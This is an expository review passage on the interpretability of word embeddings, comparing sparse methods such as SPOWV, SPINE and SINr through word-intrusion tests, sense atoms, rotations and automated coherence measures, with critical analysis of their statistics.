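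SPINE beat SPOWV by 40 percentage points on GloVe and 33 on word2vec. The dense embeddings scored barely above chance, which is 20 per cent.

The last column subtracts accuracy from the share of questions on which at least two workers agreed. The majority chose a wrong word on at least that share of the questions. Workers who saw GloVe dimensions produced a majority on 76 per cent of the questions, compared with 52 per cent for guessing, but they usually agreed on the wrong word, as the judges of SVD dimensions had in 2015. One cause may be stray words among a dimension's top words, like "taxis" in the 2009 test. Subramanian and colleagues print one SPOWV dimension, computed from GloVe, whose top words are "algebra, finite, radcliffe, mathematical, encryption". Someone looking for the odd one out might well choose "radcliffe" instead of the real intruder.

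Subramanian and colleagues credit the result partly to a neural network being more expressive than linear matrix factorisation, but the two methods differ less than this suggests. Both rebuild x as a weighted sum of dictionary rows, which is linear. The step from x to z is non-linear in sparse coding too, because changing x can switch entries of z on and off. The penalties, the cap and the choice of settings are more likely explanations, although the published tests do not show how much each contributed to the judges' scores.

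### Why SPOWV scored 71 per cent in 2015 and 28 to 42 per cent in 2018

A third experiment helps narrow down the cause. In *Word Equations*, Templeton (2020) ran the released SPOWV program on fastText vectors and tested the result with crowd workers.

| | Faruqui and colleagues | Subramanian and colleagues | Templeton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vectors | GloVe, skip-gram, Global Context, multilingual | GloVe, word2vec | fastText |
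| SPOWV dimensions | 500 to 3,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Dimensions tested | 25 with the highest variance in each embedding | 300 per set, random for SPOWV | random |
| Judges | three people | three crowd workers per question | three crowd workers per question |
| Accuracy, dense | 57% | 23% and 26% | 31% |
| Accuracy, SPOWV | 71% | 28% and 42% | 77% |

The dense vectors also scored about 30 points lower in 2018 than in 2015. Dictionary size cannot explain that drop, because dense vectors have no dictionary. Something else about the 2015 test made its questions easier, and choosing dimensions by variance is a good candidate. In a sparse code, a dimension with almost no active words has low variance, so this selection leaves out dimensions that are active too rarely to supply four related words. In the dense vectors, it may favour dimensions that reflect a broad contrast. The mix of embeddings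 could matter too, since half of the 2015 questions came from embeddings with only 48 or 50 dimensions, for which 25 dimensions are about half of the total.

Templeton's result shows that sparse vectors can score highly without selecting dimensions by variance or relying on a particular trio of judges. He chose dimensions at random and used crowd workers as judges, and SPOWV still scored 77 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 74 to 80. The way answers were counted probably doesn't explain the difference between Faruqui and colleagues' score and Subramanian and colleagues' score either. Faruqui and colleagues averaged over individual judges, while Subramanian and colleagues took a majority vote, which would normally have raised a score of 71 per cent.

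That leaves the dictionary as the most likely cause. To match SPINE, Subramanian and colleagues gave SPOWV 1,000 dimensions, an expansion of about 3.3 times, but otherwise kept its recommended settings, which Faruqui and colleagues had chosen for 10- and 20-fold expansions. When a dictionary has fewer rows, each row is used for more words and is more likely to combine unrelated themes. Subramanian and colleagues saw this in their own method, which was less interpretable with 500 dimensions than with 1,000, and more interpretable again with 2,000 or more.

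Templeton's test doesn't settle the matter, because it differed in other ways that could have raised the score. He kept only the lower-case words among the 20,000 most frequent, which removes most names, including strays like "radcliffe", because fastText's vocabulary distinguishes capitals. He also drew intruders from the bottom half of a dimension without requiring them to rank high in another, though that requirement excludes few words when there are hundreds of dimensions. None of these three studies varied the dictionary size while keeping the words, judges and starting vectors the same.

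The comparison between SPINE and SPOWV was also uneven because Subramanian and colleagues tuned SPINE for coherence, which is close to what the intrusion test measures, but compared it with a SPOWV tuned for word similarity. The judges' scores are still evidence that SPINE's dimensions are coherent, since tuning on an automatic measure can't make people find intruders. Xia and Zhu later compared the methods with an automatic ratio, which is above 1 when the top words lie closer to one another than to the intruder. SPINE scored 1.25 from GloVe and 1.28 from word2vec, SPOWV scored 1.12 and 1.08, and the dense vectors scored just under 1. They too used recommended settings for both methods, so the same reservation applies. The 2018 experiment supports the claim that SPINE is more interpretable than a SPOWV of the same size that was not tuned for coherence, but it does not show that autoencoders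 in general produce more interpretable dimensions than sparse coding.

### The cost in other tasks

Faruqui and colleagues found that their more readable sparse vectors also did better than the original embeddings on most tasks. They tested six kinds of text classification, such as telling baseball posts from hockey posts, and one set of word-similarity ratings called SimLex. Averaged over all four embeddings, SPOWV raised the score from 71.0 to 75.2. The shorter embeddings gained most, with 5.3 points for Global Context and 6.7 for the multilingual vectors, against 3.2 for GloVe and 1.4 for skip-gram. A binary version, which changes every non-zero value of a non-negative code to 1, did slightly better still on average. For these tasks, knowing which dimensions are active seems to be about as useful as knowing how active they are. Word similarity was the exception, with the sparse skip-gram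 vectors falling from 43.6 to 41.7 on SimLex.

SPINE's results were mixed, although its abstract describes the embeddings as outperforming popular ones on a diverse set of tasks. SPINE vectors made from GloVe beat the original vectors on all six classification tasks. Those made from word2vec beat the originals on three and lost on three, including sentiment analysis and noun-phrase bracketing, which involves deciding, for example, whether "blood pressure medicine" means medicine for blood pressure. The average over the six tasks rose from 79.0 to 82.1 for GloVe but only from 81.4 to 81.9 for word2vec, while SPOWV vectors made from word2vec averaged 83.3. The correlation with human similarity ratings fell in both cases, from 66.8 to 64.8 per cent for GloVe and from 68.4 to 62.8 per cent for word2vec.

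Differences of a point or two in these tests mean little. The religion task, which separates posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, has 717 test documents, so an accuracy of around 82 per cent has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Subramanian and colleagues report 83.4 per cent for SPINE from GloVe and 81.7 for SPOWV, but when Xia and Zhu repeated the comparison, SPINE got 79.8 and SPOWV 81.3. Xia and Zhu did reproduce the large improvement in telling IBM posts from Mac posts, and the weakness of sparse vectors from word2vec on noun phrases.

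Templeton's experiments suggest why sparse codes help a classifier but harm performance on word similarity. He built his dictionary from the fastText vectors of 3,000 words, so that each dimension has a label, and added 11 grammatical directions, such as one for nouns. Crowd workers found 80 per cent of the intruders in these dimensions, or 84 per cent when they saw the label as a hint. He then tested three versions of each vector: the original, the sparse code, and the dense vector rebuilt from that code.

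| Vectors | Active dimensions per word | Analogies | Film-review sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText, original | 300 | 88% | 85.4% |
| Templeton's code, weak penalty | 127 | 50% | 87.5% |
| Rebuilt from that code | 300 | 83% | 85.1% |
| Templeton's code, strong penalty | 20 | 20% | 86.5% |
| Rebuilt from that code | 300 | 33% | 83.0% |

The analogy task is to find the word that relates to "woman" as "king" relates to "man", by adding and subtracting vectors and comparing angles. With the weak penalty, the vectors rebuilt from the codes lose only 5 points, so the codes have kept most of the necessary information, but the codes themselves lose 38 points. The difference comes from measuring angles between sparse vectors, which Templeton describes as noisy. Two similar words can have somewhat different active dimensions, which lowers the cosine between their codes even though their rebuilt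 vectors are close together. With the strong penalty, most of the loss is already present in the rebuilt vectors, so it is a loss of information.

On film reviews, the order is reversed, although the rebuilt vectors contain no information that is missing from the codes. A classifier that puts weights w on the rebuilt vector zD computes zDw, which is the same as putting weights Dw on the code z. A classifier working directly on the code can use those weights or any others, so it has about 3,000 adjustable weights, compared with 300 for the dense classifier. The additional weights can explain the gain even if the dimensions are not interpretable. Subramanian and colleagues offer a different explanation, that sparse dimensions capture the salient characteristics of a concept and so make learning easier. Both explanations may be true, but a better classification score alone is not evidence that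 the dimensions correspond to human concepts.

The two aims conflict most clearly when a single method is pushed towards interpretability. With 2,000 or more dimensions, SPINE became more interpretable but, according to Subramanian and colleagues, did severely worse on the other tasks. In the extreme case they describe, every word has its own dimension. Such dimensions would be easy to label, but similar words would have nothing in common. The dimensions would also fail the word-intrusion test, because only one word would have a value above zero and the other three "top" words would be arbitrary. The test rewards dimensions shared by several related words, and such dimensions also make an embedding useful. Interpretability as the test measures it therefore need not conflict with usefulness until the dimensions become very narrow.

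Faruqui and colleagues, by contrast, found that the average task score of SPOWV from GloVe rose up to 3,000 dimensions and then declined. How much a longer code lowers task scores therefore depends on the method and on how well the input can still be reconstructed from the code.

### Dictionary directions as word senses

Researchers tested SPOWV and SPINE by reading the words on a dimension, starting with those that had the highest values. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) instead examined the sparse-coding dictionary itself. They asked how an ordinary embedding represents a word with several senses, such as "tie", which has a single vector for clothing, drawn matches and knots.

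Their answer is that the vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors that the separate senses would have had:

v(tie) ≈ α₁ v(tie, clothing) + α₂ v(tie, match) + α₃ v(tie, knot) + …

They derive this from a simplified model of how text arises. Each point in a text has a hidden topic vector c, and a word w appears there with probability proportional to exp(c · v(w)), so words whose vectors point in the direction of c are likely. Under this model, a word's vector equals the average of its neighbours' vectors over all its occurrences, up to one linear transformation that is the same for every word. If a third of the occurrences of "tie" are about clothing and the rest about matches, the average over all occurrences is one third of the clothing average plus two thirds of the match average. The linear transformation preserves this sum, so the word's vector also weights each sense by its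 frequency.

To check this, Arora and colleagues created artificial ambiguous words. They picked 1,000 random pairs of words, replaced both words in each pair with a single new word throughout Wikipedia, and trained vectors for the new words. With GloVe, the average cosine similarity between the trained vector and the predicted mixture was 0.91. It was still 0.77 when they merged 30,000 pairs, about 90 per cent of the vocabulary.

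Infinitely many sets of vectors add up to the same total, so a sum alone doesn't reveal its parts. Arora and colleagues therefore required different words to share parts. The clothing sense of "tie", for example, should use a direction that "shoe" and "jacket" also use. This requirement leads back to sparse coding. Their dictionary has about 2,000 rows for vectors of 300 numbers, and they limit each word to five active rows instead of using an L1 penalty. They call the rows atoms of discourse. *xSense* (2018) treats these atoms and the rows of SPINE's decoder as the same kind of basic semantic component, and both do play the same role in rebuilding a word vector.

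Arora and colleagues interpret an atom by listing the words whose vectors point closest to its direction. One atom is close to "instagram, twitter, facebook", and another to "membrane, mitochondria, cytosol". The five atoms of "spring" relate to time of year, vehicle suspension, flowers, streams and weather. Those of "tie" relate to clothing, league seasons, goalless matches and electrical wiring, but also to opera singers. Arora and colleagues note that the last one or two atoms of a word are often mistakes. Using more atoms per word would produce more mistakes, because the squared weights of a word's atoms add up to roughly the squared length of its vector. As atoms are added, some weights must shrink until they are indistinguishable from noise.

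Arora and colleagues did not restrict the weights to positive values, yet most came out positive. This gives some independent support for non-negative codes, which earlier work had justified on psychological grounds. They suggest that the topics present in a text explain a word's appearance better than absent ones do. They excluded about 100 atoms as meaningless because these were either close to no words or used by a great many.

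When they repeated the procedure from different random starting points, a large fraction of the atoms in one run had a very close match in another. SPINE may be less stable. Xia and Zhu trained it twice and report an overlap of only 7 per cent between the "top 5 dimensions". The numbering of dimensions is arbitrary in each run, and they do not explain how they matched dimensions between the two, so the figure is hard to compare with the result for atoms.

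### The police line-up test

Arora and colleagues adapted the intruder idea into a "police line-up" to test the senses against human performance. They took 200 ambiguous words with 704 senses in WordNet. College students described each sense with eight related words taken from dictionary definitions and examples. The list for one sense of "bat" was "navigate nocturnal mouse wing cave sonic fly dark". Each question showed a word with 20 such lists, some for its own senses and the others for senses of randomly chosen words. The task was to pick out the lists for the word's own senses.

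The algorithm finds the five atoms of the word and of its inflected forms, such as plurals. For each atom, it scores every list by how similar the list is to the atom and to the word's own vector, after subtracting the list's average similarity to all atoms and all words. The subtraction keeps lists of generally popular words from always scoring highest. The algorithm then takes the two highest-scoring lists for each atom and returns those with the highest scores overall.

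When the algorithm returned four lists per question, 65 per cent of them were correct (precision), and they covered 75 per cent of the true senses (recall). Four random picks out of 20 would achieve about 18 per cent precision and 20 per cent recall. Arora and colleagues gave the same questions to science and engineering graduate students at American universities and told them that a word has 3.5 senses on average. The algorithm did about as well as the non-native speakers among them, who had used or studied English for 7 to 10 years.

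People took the same test as the algorithm, and their scores serve as a benchmark. Unlike participants in a word-intrusion test, they never saw an atom or judged whether its words belonged together. The result therefore supports the claim that the vectors contain information about a word's several senses. The evidence that individual atoms are coherent is the printed word lists.

Even the atoms' contribution to the score is uncertain. Arora and colleagues included the word's own vector in the scoring because 2,000 atoms are too few to represent all the senses in WordNet. That vector by itself would favour lists related to any of the word's senses. They don't report results for the same algorithm with the word vector alone, a comparison that would isolate the effect of the atoms.

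Replacing the underlying embedding with GloVe lowered precision by 2.3 points and recall by 5.8, whereas replacing it with 300-dimension NNSE vectors lowered them by 25 and 28 points. In 2012, judges had found the intruder in 92 per cent of NNSE's dimensions at that size. An embedding can thus have dimensions with coherent top words and still do poorly at recovering all the senses of a given word.

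## 2017 to 2024: replications, and why the scores cannot be compared directly

SPOWV and SPINE give a dense embedding new axes, and they also convert its vectors into ones with more dimensions and mostly zero values. Judges found the new dimensions easier to interpret, but it was impossible to tell from their scores whether the new axes or the longer, sparser vectors were responsible. A rotation separates the two changes because it gives the embedding new axes without adding dimensions.

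### Rotating dense vectors

Park, Bak and Oh (2017), in *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, borrowed a procedure from psychological testing. Psychologists designing a questionnaire use factor analysis to reduce the answers to a few underlying factors, then rotate the factors until each question depends mainly on one of them. In one of the paper's examples, the statement "Engineering fascinates me" has values of 0.67 and 0.63 on two factors before rotation, and 0.16 and 0.91 after it.

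For word vectors, the procedure multiplies the table of all vectors by a matrix and chooses that matrix to minimise

f = (1 − κ) Σ λᵢⱼ² λᵢₗ² + κ Σ λᵢⱼ² λₖⱼ²,

where λᵢⱼ is the value of word i on dimension j after the rotation. The first sum runs over every word and every pair of different dimensions, so it is large when words have large values on several dimensions. The second runs over every dimension and every pair of different words, so it is large when many words share a dimension. The setting κ, between 0 and 1, balances them. With κ at 0, a word with the values (0.71, 0.71) contributes 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the same word turned to (1, 0) contributes nothing. Like the L1 penalty, this formula favours vectors that lie along an axis.

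Park and colleagues trained 300-dimensional skip-gram and GloVe vectors on the English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 306,491 words. They compared several rotations of these vectors with the originals and with 3,000-dimensional SPOWV codes. They considered human judges impractical for so many conditions, so they measured word intrusion with a distance ratio. This is the average distance between the intruder and a dimension's top five words, divided by the average distance among those five words. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a 2021 survey, incorrectly describes the evaluation as a word-intrusion test with human judges.

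| Vectors | Dimensions | Ratio, skip-gram | Ratio, GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 300 | 1.258 | 1.095 |
| SPOWV | 3,000 | 1.089 | 1.050 |
| SPOWV, non-negative | 3,000 | 1.081 | 1.074 |
| Best rotation with axes at right angles | 300 | 1.596 | 1.289 |
| Best rotation with slanted axes | 300 | 1.398 | 1.225 |

A rotation that keeps the axes at right angles preserves cosines, so the rise from 1.258 to 1.596 can only come from changes in which words appear together in the questions. The lists of top words also improved. A random dimension of the original skip-gram vectors has the top words "householder, asked, indicted, there, ethnic", while a dimension of the rotated vectors has "twitter, facebook, youtube, myspace, internet".

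The low ratios for SPOWV are less convincing. Human judges identified the intruder more often in SPOWV's dimensions than in dense ones in 2015, 2018 and 2020, and Xia and Zhu, using a similar ratio, also ranked SPOWV above the dense vectors. Park and colleagues measure the cosine distance between two words but do not say whether they used the sparse codes or the original vectors. If they used the codes, the noise that Templeton observed in the cosines of sparse vectors would push the ratio towards 1, even for a coherent dimension.

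The experiment suggests that readable dimensions need neither longer vectors nor exact zeros. Sparsity may still matter, because the formula rewards vectors with only a few large values. The best results came with κ close to 0, where the formula penalises words spread over many dimensions. With κ at 1, it penalises only dimensions shared by many words, and the skip-gram ratio reached just 1.300. Choosing the axes by another rule may help much less. In 2012, judges found the intruder in fewer than half of the dimensions produced by SVD, which chooses axes by how much variation they capture. *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022), which used a language model as the judge, did find an improvement over raw word2vec dimensions with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent axes.

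Park and colleagues also looked at both ends of each dimension. In their best skip-gram rotation, the ratio was almost as high for the lowest-valued words as for the highest-valued ones (1.499 against 1.596). But within a single dimension, a high ratio at one end tended to go with a low ratio at the other (rank correlation −0.73). When they used whichever end had the larger absolute values, the overall ratio rose to 2.442. Most word-intrusion tests show judges only the high end, so they may underrate dense dimensions.

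### Giving the judges a label

In the SPOWV, SPINE and rotation experiments, readers had to work out what each dimension was about. Templeton used a dictionary of real word vectors, so each dimension already had a word as its label. He chose the 3,000 words from about 11,000 lower-case nouns, verbs and adjectives among the 30,000 most frequent words. He picked them one at a time, favouring words close to many others but unlike those already chosen. In the resulting code, "carbon" is 0.79 × nitrogen + 0.3 × fossil + 0.13 × wood, plus smaller terms and some grammatical ones. Some labels fit less well. The top words for the dimension labelled "shall" are "henceforth, herein, hereafter, thereof, hereby", which share a formal tone more than a meaning.

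In half of the intrusion tests on these vectors, workers were shown the label as a hint. One question showed the hint "ant" above the words "beetle, insect, devote, bee, ants". Templeton's undergraduate thesis, *Inherently Interpretable Sparse Word Embeddings through Sparse Coding* (2020), gives the full counts, which exclude some answers from one worker whose accuracy was close to chance.

| Vectors | Correct answers | 95% interval | All three judges correct | Pairs of judges who agreed |
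|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 31% (253 of 826) | 27–34% | 12% | 43% |
| SPOWV | 77% (639 of 829) | 74–80% | 63% | 72% |
| Templeton's code | 80% (661 of 827) | 77–83% | 67% | 76% |
| Templeton's code, with hint | 84% (690 of 822) | 81–86% | 70% | 78% |

Templeton reports the four-point gain from the hint as statistically significant (p = 0.040). His intervals, and apparently this p-value, treat every answer as independent, although three workers answered each question and tended to get the same ones right. If each worker had an independent 80 per cent chance of being right, all three would be right on 51 per cent of the questions, but the actual figure was 67 per cent. Allowing for this makes the standard errors roughly 40 per cent larger, so the gain is only about 1.5 standard errors. The hint probably helped, but the evidence is weaker than the reported p-value, unless both versions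 used the same questions, which would make the comparison more precise.

The seven-point lead over SPOWV is still about two and a half standard errors after the same adjustment. But that lead comes from comparing workers who had a hint with workers who did not, since SPOWV's learned dictionary has no labels to show. Without hints, the lead is only three points, well within the margin of error. Restricting the dictionary to real words therefore did not measurably reduce coherence, and may not have improved it either.

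A hint also changes what the test measures, from whether the words fit one another to whether the label fits the words. A worker given the label "ant" can compare each word with it and reject "devote" without noticing what the other four have in common. Templeton did not try misleading labels, which would have shown how much workers relied on the hints.

The name Adly Templeton appears again on two later papers from Anthropic, an AI company. Templeton is a core contributor to the 2023 paper by Bricken and colleagues and the first author of *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which extracted sparse autoencoder features from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. This is probably the same person, because the name is uncommon and the method is closely related. The author lists don't confirm it, since they list only Williams College as the affiliation for 2020 and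 only Anthropic for the later papers.

### SPINE in French

Prouteau, Dugué and colleagues (2022), in *Are Embedding Spaces Interpretable?*, retested SPINE under conditions they considered more realistic. They trained it on 330 million words of French news, after reducing each word to its dictionary form and removing function words. They kept every word that occurred at least ten times, which gave a vocabulary of 323,000 words, compared with 15,000 in the original experiment. They otherwise kept SPINE's 2018 settings, including 1,000 dimensions computed from word2vec vectors.

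The judges were 19 master's students in language technology. Each answered 99 questions within an hour, for a total of 1,881 answers, 627 for each of three embeddings. Each question showed three top words and one intruder. Students could mark a word as clearly the intruder, probably the intruder, or less likely to be the intruder. This let them show that they were hesitating between two words, or that they thought all four words belonged together or that none did. Prouteau and colleagues report cumulative percentages, which the table separates into single outcomes. SINr-1 and SINr-2 are two versions of their own method.

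| Answer | SPINE | SINr-1 | SINr-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure, and right | 36% | 31% | 35% |
| Hesitated between the intruder and another word | 20% | 22% | 25% |
| Thought all four words belonged together | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| Sure, but wrong | 14% | 18% | 12% |
| Hesitated between two wrong words | 10% | 10% | 11% |
| Saw no coherence at all | 19% | 14% | 15% |

Students identified SPINE's intruder with certainty in 36 per cent of the tests, or in 56 per cent if correct but hesitant answers count. Crowd workers had identified it in 75 per cent in 2018. Prouteau and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger vocabulary and the finer answer scale. The scale certainly matters, because students were sure of their choice in only half of the SPINE tests, and were right in 72 per cent of those.

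Agreement was modest, with at least two students giving the same answer in 56 per cent of the tests and three in 17 per cent. Fleiss' kappa was 0.23 overall, which Prouteau and colleagues call fair. One would expect a lower kappa than in earlier tests, because two students counted as disagreeing if they favoured the same word with different degrees of confidence.

### SINr: communities of words as dimensions

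SINr builds its dimensions from a network of words instead of starting from dense vectors. Each word is a node, and two words that occur together are linked, with the link weighted by how often they do. The Louvain algorithm then divides the network into communities with many strong links inside them and few between them. Each community becomes a dimension, and a word's value on it depends on how strongly the word is linked to that community. In the current version, a word with 40 per cent of its link weight going to one community and 60 per cent to another has the values 0.4 and 0.6 on those two dimensions and zero on the rest.

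The Louvain algorithm produces a hierarchy of communities, from small ones to larger ones that contain them. SINr-1 uses a finer level, with 22,807 communities, and SINr-2 a coarser one, with 4,708. SINr-2 scored about as well as SPINE, and it took 1 hour to train, compared with 17.2 hours for word2vec and SPINE together. The score comparison slightly favours SINr, though, because Prouteau and colleagues picked SPINE's 200 test dimensions with equal probability but were more likely to pick SINr dimensions with more active words. Very small communities, which may not contain three related words, therefore appeared less often.

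Prouteau and colleagues suggest that SINr trades interpretability for performance, because SINr-2 had more readable dimensions than SINr-1, while finer divisions of an English corpus matched human similarity ratings better. The similarity result is well supported, but the readability result is not, because the four-point difference between the two embeddings is about one and a half standard errors, even if all 627 answers per embedding count as independent.

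Prouteau, Dugué and Guillot (2024), in *From Communities to Interpretable Network and Word Embedding*, renamed the method SINr-NR and added a variant, SINr-MF, that learns its values by gradient descent. They did not use SINr-MF on text because it scales poorly to large vocabularies. They also began to discard links between words that occur together less often than chance predicts. On the 100-million-word British National Corpus, SINr-NR then matched SPINE on a standard set of similarity ratings, with a correlation of 0.66, while word2vec reached 0.72. Training took about 9 minutes for SINr-NR and 10 hours for SPINE.

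The most useful addition is a test of stability, in which Prouteau and colleagues trained each method ten times on the same text and compared every word's nearest neighbours across runs. Between two runs, usually more than 80 per cent of the neighbours changed for SPINE, compared with 38 to 50 per cent for word2vec and even fewer for SINr-NR. Some of SPINE's instability comes from the word2vec vectors it is built on, but it evidently adds more. Comparing neighbours avoids the need to match dimensions between runs, which Xia and Zhu's 7 per cent overlap figure depends on. SINr-NR's communities also recurred almost unchanged, so a meaning found in one run will probably still apply after retraining.

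The 2024 paper also shows how a reader can use the dimensions. The three strongest dimensions for "mint" have the top words "tbsp, oregano, diced", "Gibson, gigged, charvel" and "minted, minting, hoards". The second group comes from advertisements in the corpus for used guitars in mint condition, and a reader who didn't know about them could take it for a mistake.

For human judgements, the 2024 paper relies on the French test of 2022. It compares SINr's 62 per cent in that test with the 26 per cent that word2vec scored in Subramanian and colleagues' experiment. The 62 per cent includes hesitations and even the tests in which students thought the intruder belonged with the other words. Subramanian and colleagues' experiment was in a different language, used five words per question instead of four, and required workers to choose one word as the intruder. The closest SINr equivalent to word2vec's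 26 per cent is 35 per cent. The French test also included no dense embedding, which could have shown how hard its questions were.

### Correcting for chance

Guessing finds one intruder in four in the French test, one in five in most of the others, and one in six in the test of 2012. A standard correction puts such scores on one scale:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance).

The corrected score is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. If judges know the answer to some share of the questions and guess on the rest, the corrected score equals that share. For NNSE with 300 dimensions, it is (0.9233 − 0.1667) / 0.8333, or 0.91. SPINE's best result gives (0.7483 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 0.69, and the French result gives (0.36 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.15.

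| Test | Words per question | Sparse vectors | Corrected | Dense vectors | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, NNSE and SVD, 300 dimensions | 6 | 92.33% | 0.91 | 46.33% | 0.36 |
| 2015, SPOWV and its inputs | 5 | 71% | 0.64 | 57% | 0.46 |
| 2018, SPINE and word2vec | 5 | 74.83% | 0.69 | 26.08% | 0.08 |
| 2020, SPOWV and fastText | 5 | 77% | 0.71 | 31% | 0.13 |
| 2022, SPINE in French | 4 | 36% | 0.15 | not tested | – |

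Prouteau and colleagues chose SPINE as their baseline partly because they considered it more interpretable than NNSE. But Subramanian and colleagues' intrusion test did not include NNSE, and NNSE's score from a separate test was higher than SPINE's, with or without the correction. The higher score doesn't prove that NNSE is the better method, because the correction removes only one of many differences between the tests.

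The French figure of 0.15 is too low, because the formula assumes that judges who don't know the answer guess. These students could instead hesitate between two words or say they saw no intruder, so they missed some correct answers that guessing would have produced. If those who hesitated had picked one of their two words at random, and those who saw no intruder had picked at random among four, SPINE's accuracy would have been about 51 per cent and its corrected score 0.35. The answer format may therefore account for more than a third of the apparent fall from 0.69 to 0.15.

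Majority voting, by contrast, raises the reported figure when judges are usually right. The figures for 2012 and 2018 are majority votes of three judges, while those for 2015, 2020 and 2022 count each answer separately. If judges err independently, NNSE's 92 per cent corresponds to about 83 per cent for a single judge, and SPINE's 75 per cent to about 62. Corrected for chance, those scores would be 0.80 and 0.53. But judges tend to miss the same intruders, so voting raises the figures less than this, and the single-judge figures probably lie between these estimates and the reported ones. Majority voting also lowers the chance level. Three people guessing among six words produce a majority for the intruder only 7 per cent of the time, so the correction for 2012 should subtract less. This hardly affects NNSE, but it would raise SVD's score from 0.36 to about 0.42.

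### What the questions are made of

Using fewer words per question changes how hard the question is, as well as the odds of a lucky guess. Suppose each top word has a 5 per cent chance of being unrelated to the rest. A set of three top words then has no unrelated word 86 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for a set of five, which makes the shorter question easier. But when one of the three top words is unrelated, the question contains only two related words alongside two unrelated ones (the stray and the intruder), and the theme may no longer be visible.

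Vocabulary size matters because the test uses only the top-ranked words. Taking four words from 15,000 selects the top 1 in 3,750, while taking three from 323,000 selects roughly the top 1 in 108,000. Many of the candidates in the larger vocabulary occur only a few dozen times, so their vectors are unreliable. SPINE may have another problem, because its training pushes active values towards their maximum of 1. If 15 per cent of the values on a dimension are active, as the 2018 settings allow, about 48,000 French words are active, and many could tie for first place, which would make the choice of the "top three" arbitrary. Prouteau and colleagues do not report how they handled ties.

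Researchers also differ in which dimensions they test. Subramanian and colleagues sampled dimensions at random, which gives an estimate of how interpretable a typical dimension is. Faruqui and colleagues selected dimensions by variance, and the SINr test used dimensions selected by activity, so those results describe only the dimensions that do the most to distinguish words.

The rule for choosing intruders affects sparse and dense vectors differently. Prouteau and colleagues took intruders from the bottom 30 per cent of a dimension instead of the bottom half. This makes little difference for sparse vectors, since most words in either range have the value zero. In a dense dimension, an intruder from near the middle may be only slightly less typical than the top words, and a strongly negative one may even be related to them. For example, one of Park and colleagues' rotated dimensions has "years,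 month, weeks, days, decades" at the top and "many, several, ago, numerous, various" at the bottom, and a judge might well accept "ago" among words for time. This puts dense vectors at a disadvantage, but the effect on average scores is probably small because few words are that extreme.

The requirement that the intruder be in the top tenth of another dimension is hard to apply to sparse vectors. In NNSE's 1,000-dimension model, about 5 per cent of the vocabulary has a nonzero value on an average dimension. About half of that dimension's top tenth therefore consists of words with the value zero, and which of these qualify depends on how the program orders ties.

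Finally, a judge can succeed or fail for reasons that have little to do with coherence. *SEMIE* (2021), which tested SPINE and SPOWV on small specialised collections of text, gives the example "hyundai, crumbled, spectra, suzuki, kia". A judge could pick out the intruder, "crumbled", just because it is the only verb, while someone who doesn't know that the Spectra was a Kia model might choose "spectra". Prouteau and colleagues removed all names except those of organisations from their questions, which reduces the second problem but also removes dimensions' most distinctive words. Templeton's restriction to common lower-case words has the same drawback.

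The test also requires new human work for every embedding and gives only a yes or a no for each dimension, an objection raised in *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017). With three judges and five words, even that answer is unreliable. If the judges merely guess, at least two of them will pick the intruder about 10 per cent of the time, so roughly 100 of 1,000 meaningless dimensions would pass.

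## 2014 to 2024: replacing the human judge of words

Comparing 20 settings of a 1,000-dimension embedding, with three judges for every dimension, takes 60,000 answers. A formula takes almost no work to run and gives the same result every time, so researchers can also use it to choose settings automatically, as Subramanian and colleagues did for SPINE. To replace human judges, researchers have tried word counts from a large text, distances inside the embedding, ready-made lists of related words, and finally language models.

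### Counting how often the top words occur together

Coherence measures, like the intrusion test, come from work on topic models. Words that belong together should occur near each other in ordinary text more often than chance predicts, and a program can count how often they do. Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014), in *Machine Reading Tea Leaves*, checked several such measures against the human answers that Chang and colleagues had collected in 2009. The simplest one takes pointwise mutual information (PMI), which Murphy and colleagues had used to prepare NNSE's word counts, and adds it up over every pair of top words u and v:

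coherence = Σ log [P(u, v) / (P(u) P(v))],

where P(u) is the share of short passages in a large reference text that contain u, and P(u, v) is the share that contain both words.

Two words that always occur together have a PMI of ln 100, or 4.6, if each occurs in 1 passage in 100. If each occurs in only 1 passage in 10,000, their PMI is 9.2, although they are no more closely linked. Normalised PMI (NPMI) divides PMI by −log P(u, v), which gives 1 for both pairs. This reduces the bias towards rare words but doesn't remove it. If each word appeared in only a tenth of the other's passages, NPMI would be 0.33 for the common pair and 0.6 for the rare one.

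The bias affects scores in practice. People gave the topics "cell, hormone, insulin, muscle, receptor" and "city, county, district, population, town" the same top rating. On a scale from 0 to 1, PMI scored them 0.61 and 0.34, while NPMI's scores were closer, at 0.59 and 0.52.

The table below gives the correlation of four measures with human intrusion accuracy, first for scores averaged over whole topic models and then for single topics. The third measure compares the contexts in which the top words occur. The fourth is a program that learns to use word counts to identify the intruder. Its training needs no human answers because the intruders are already known.

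| Measure | Models, Wikipedia | Models, New York Times | Single topics, Wikipedia | Single topics, New York Times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings by people | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| NPMI | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Similarity of contexts | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Intruder-finding program | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The high correlations for whole models come from only nine models per corpus, and averaging over many topics cancels out much of the error. The figures for single topics are more relevant to whether a particular dimension means something, and there NPMI accounts for only 31 to 40 per cent of the variation in human accuracy. Some of the rest is noise in the human answers, since two groups' answers to the same questions correlated at only 0.74 and 0.77. A coherence measure can therefore help to rank embeddings, but it is weak evidence about any single dimension.

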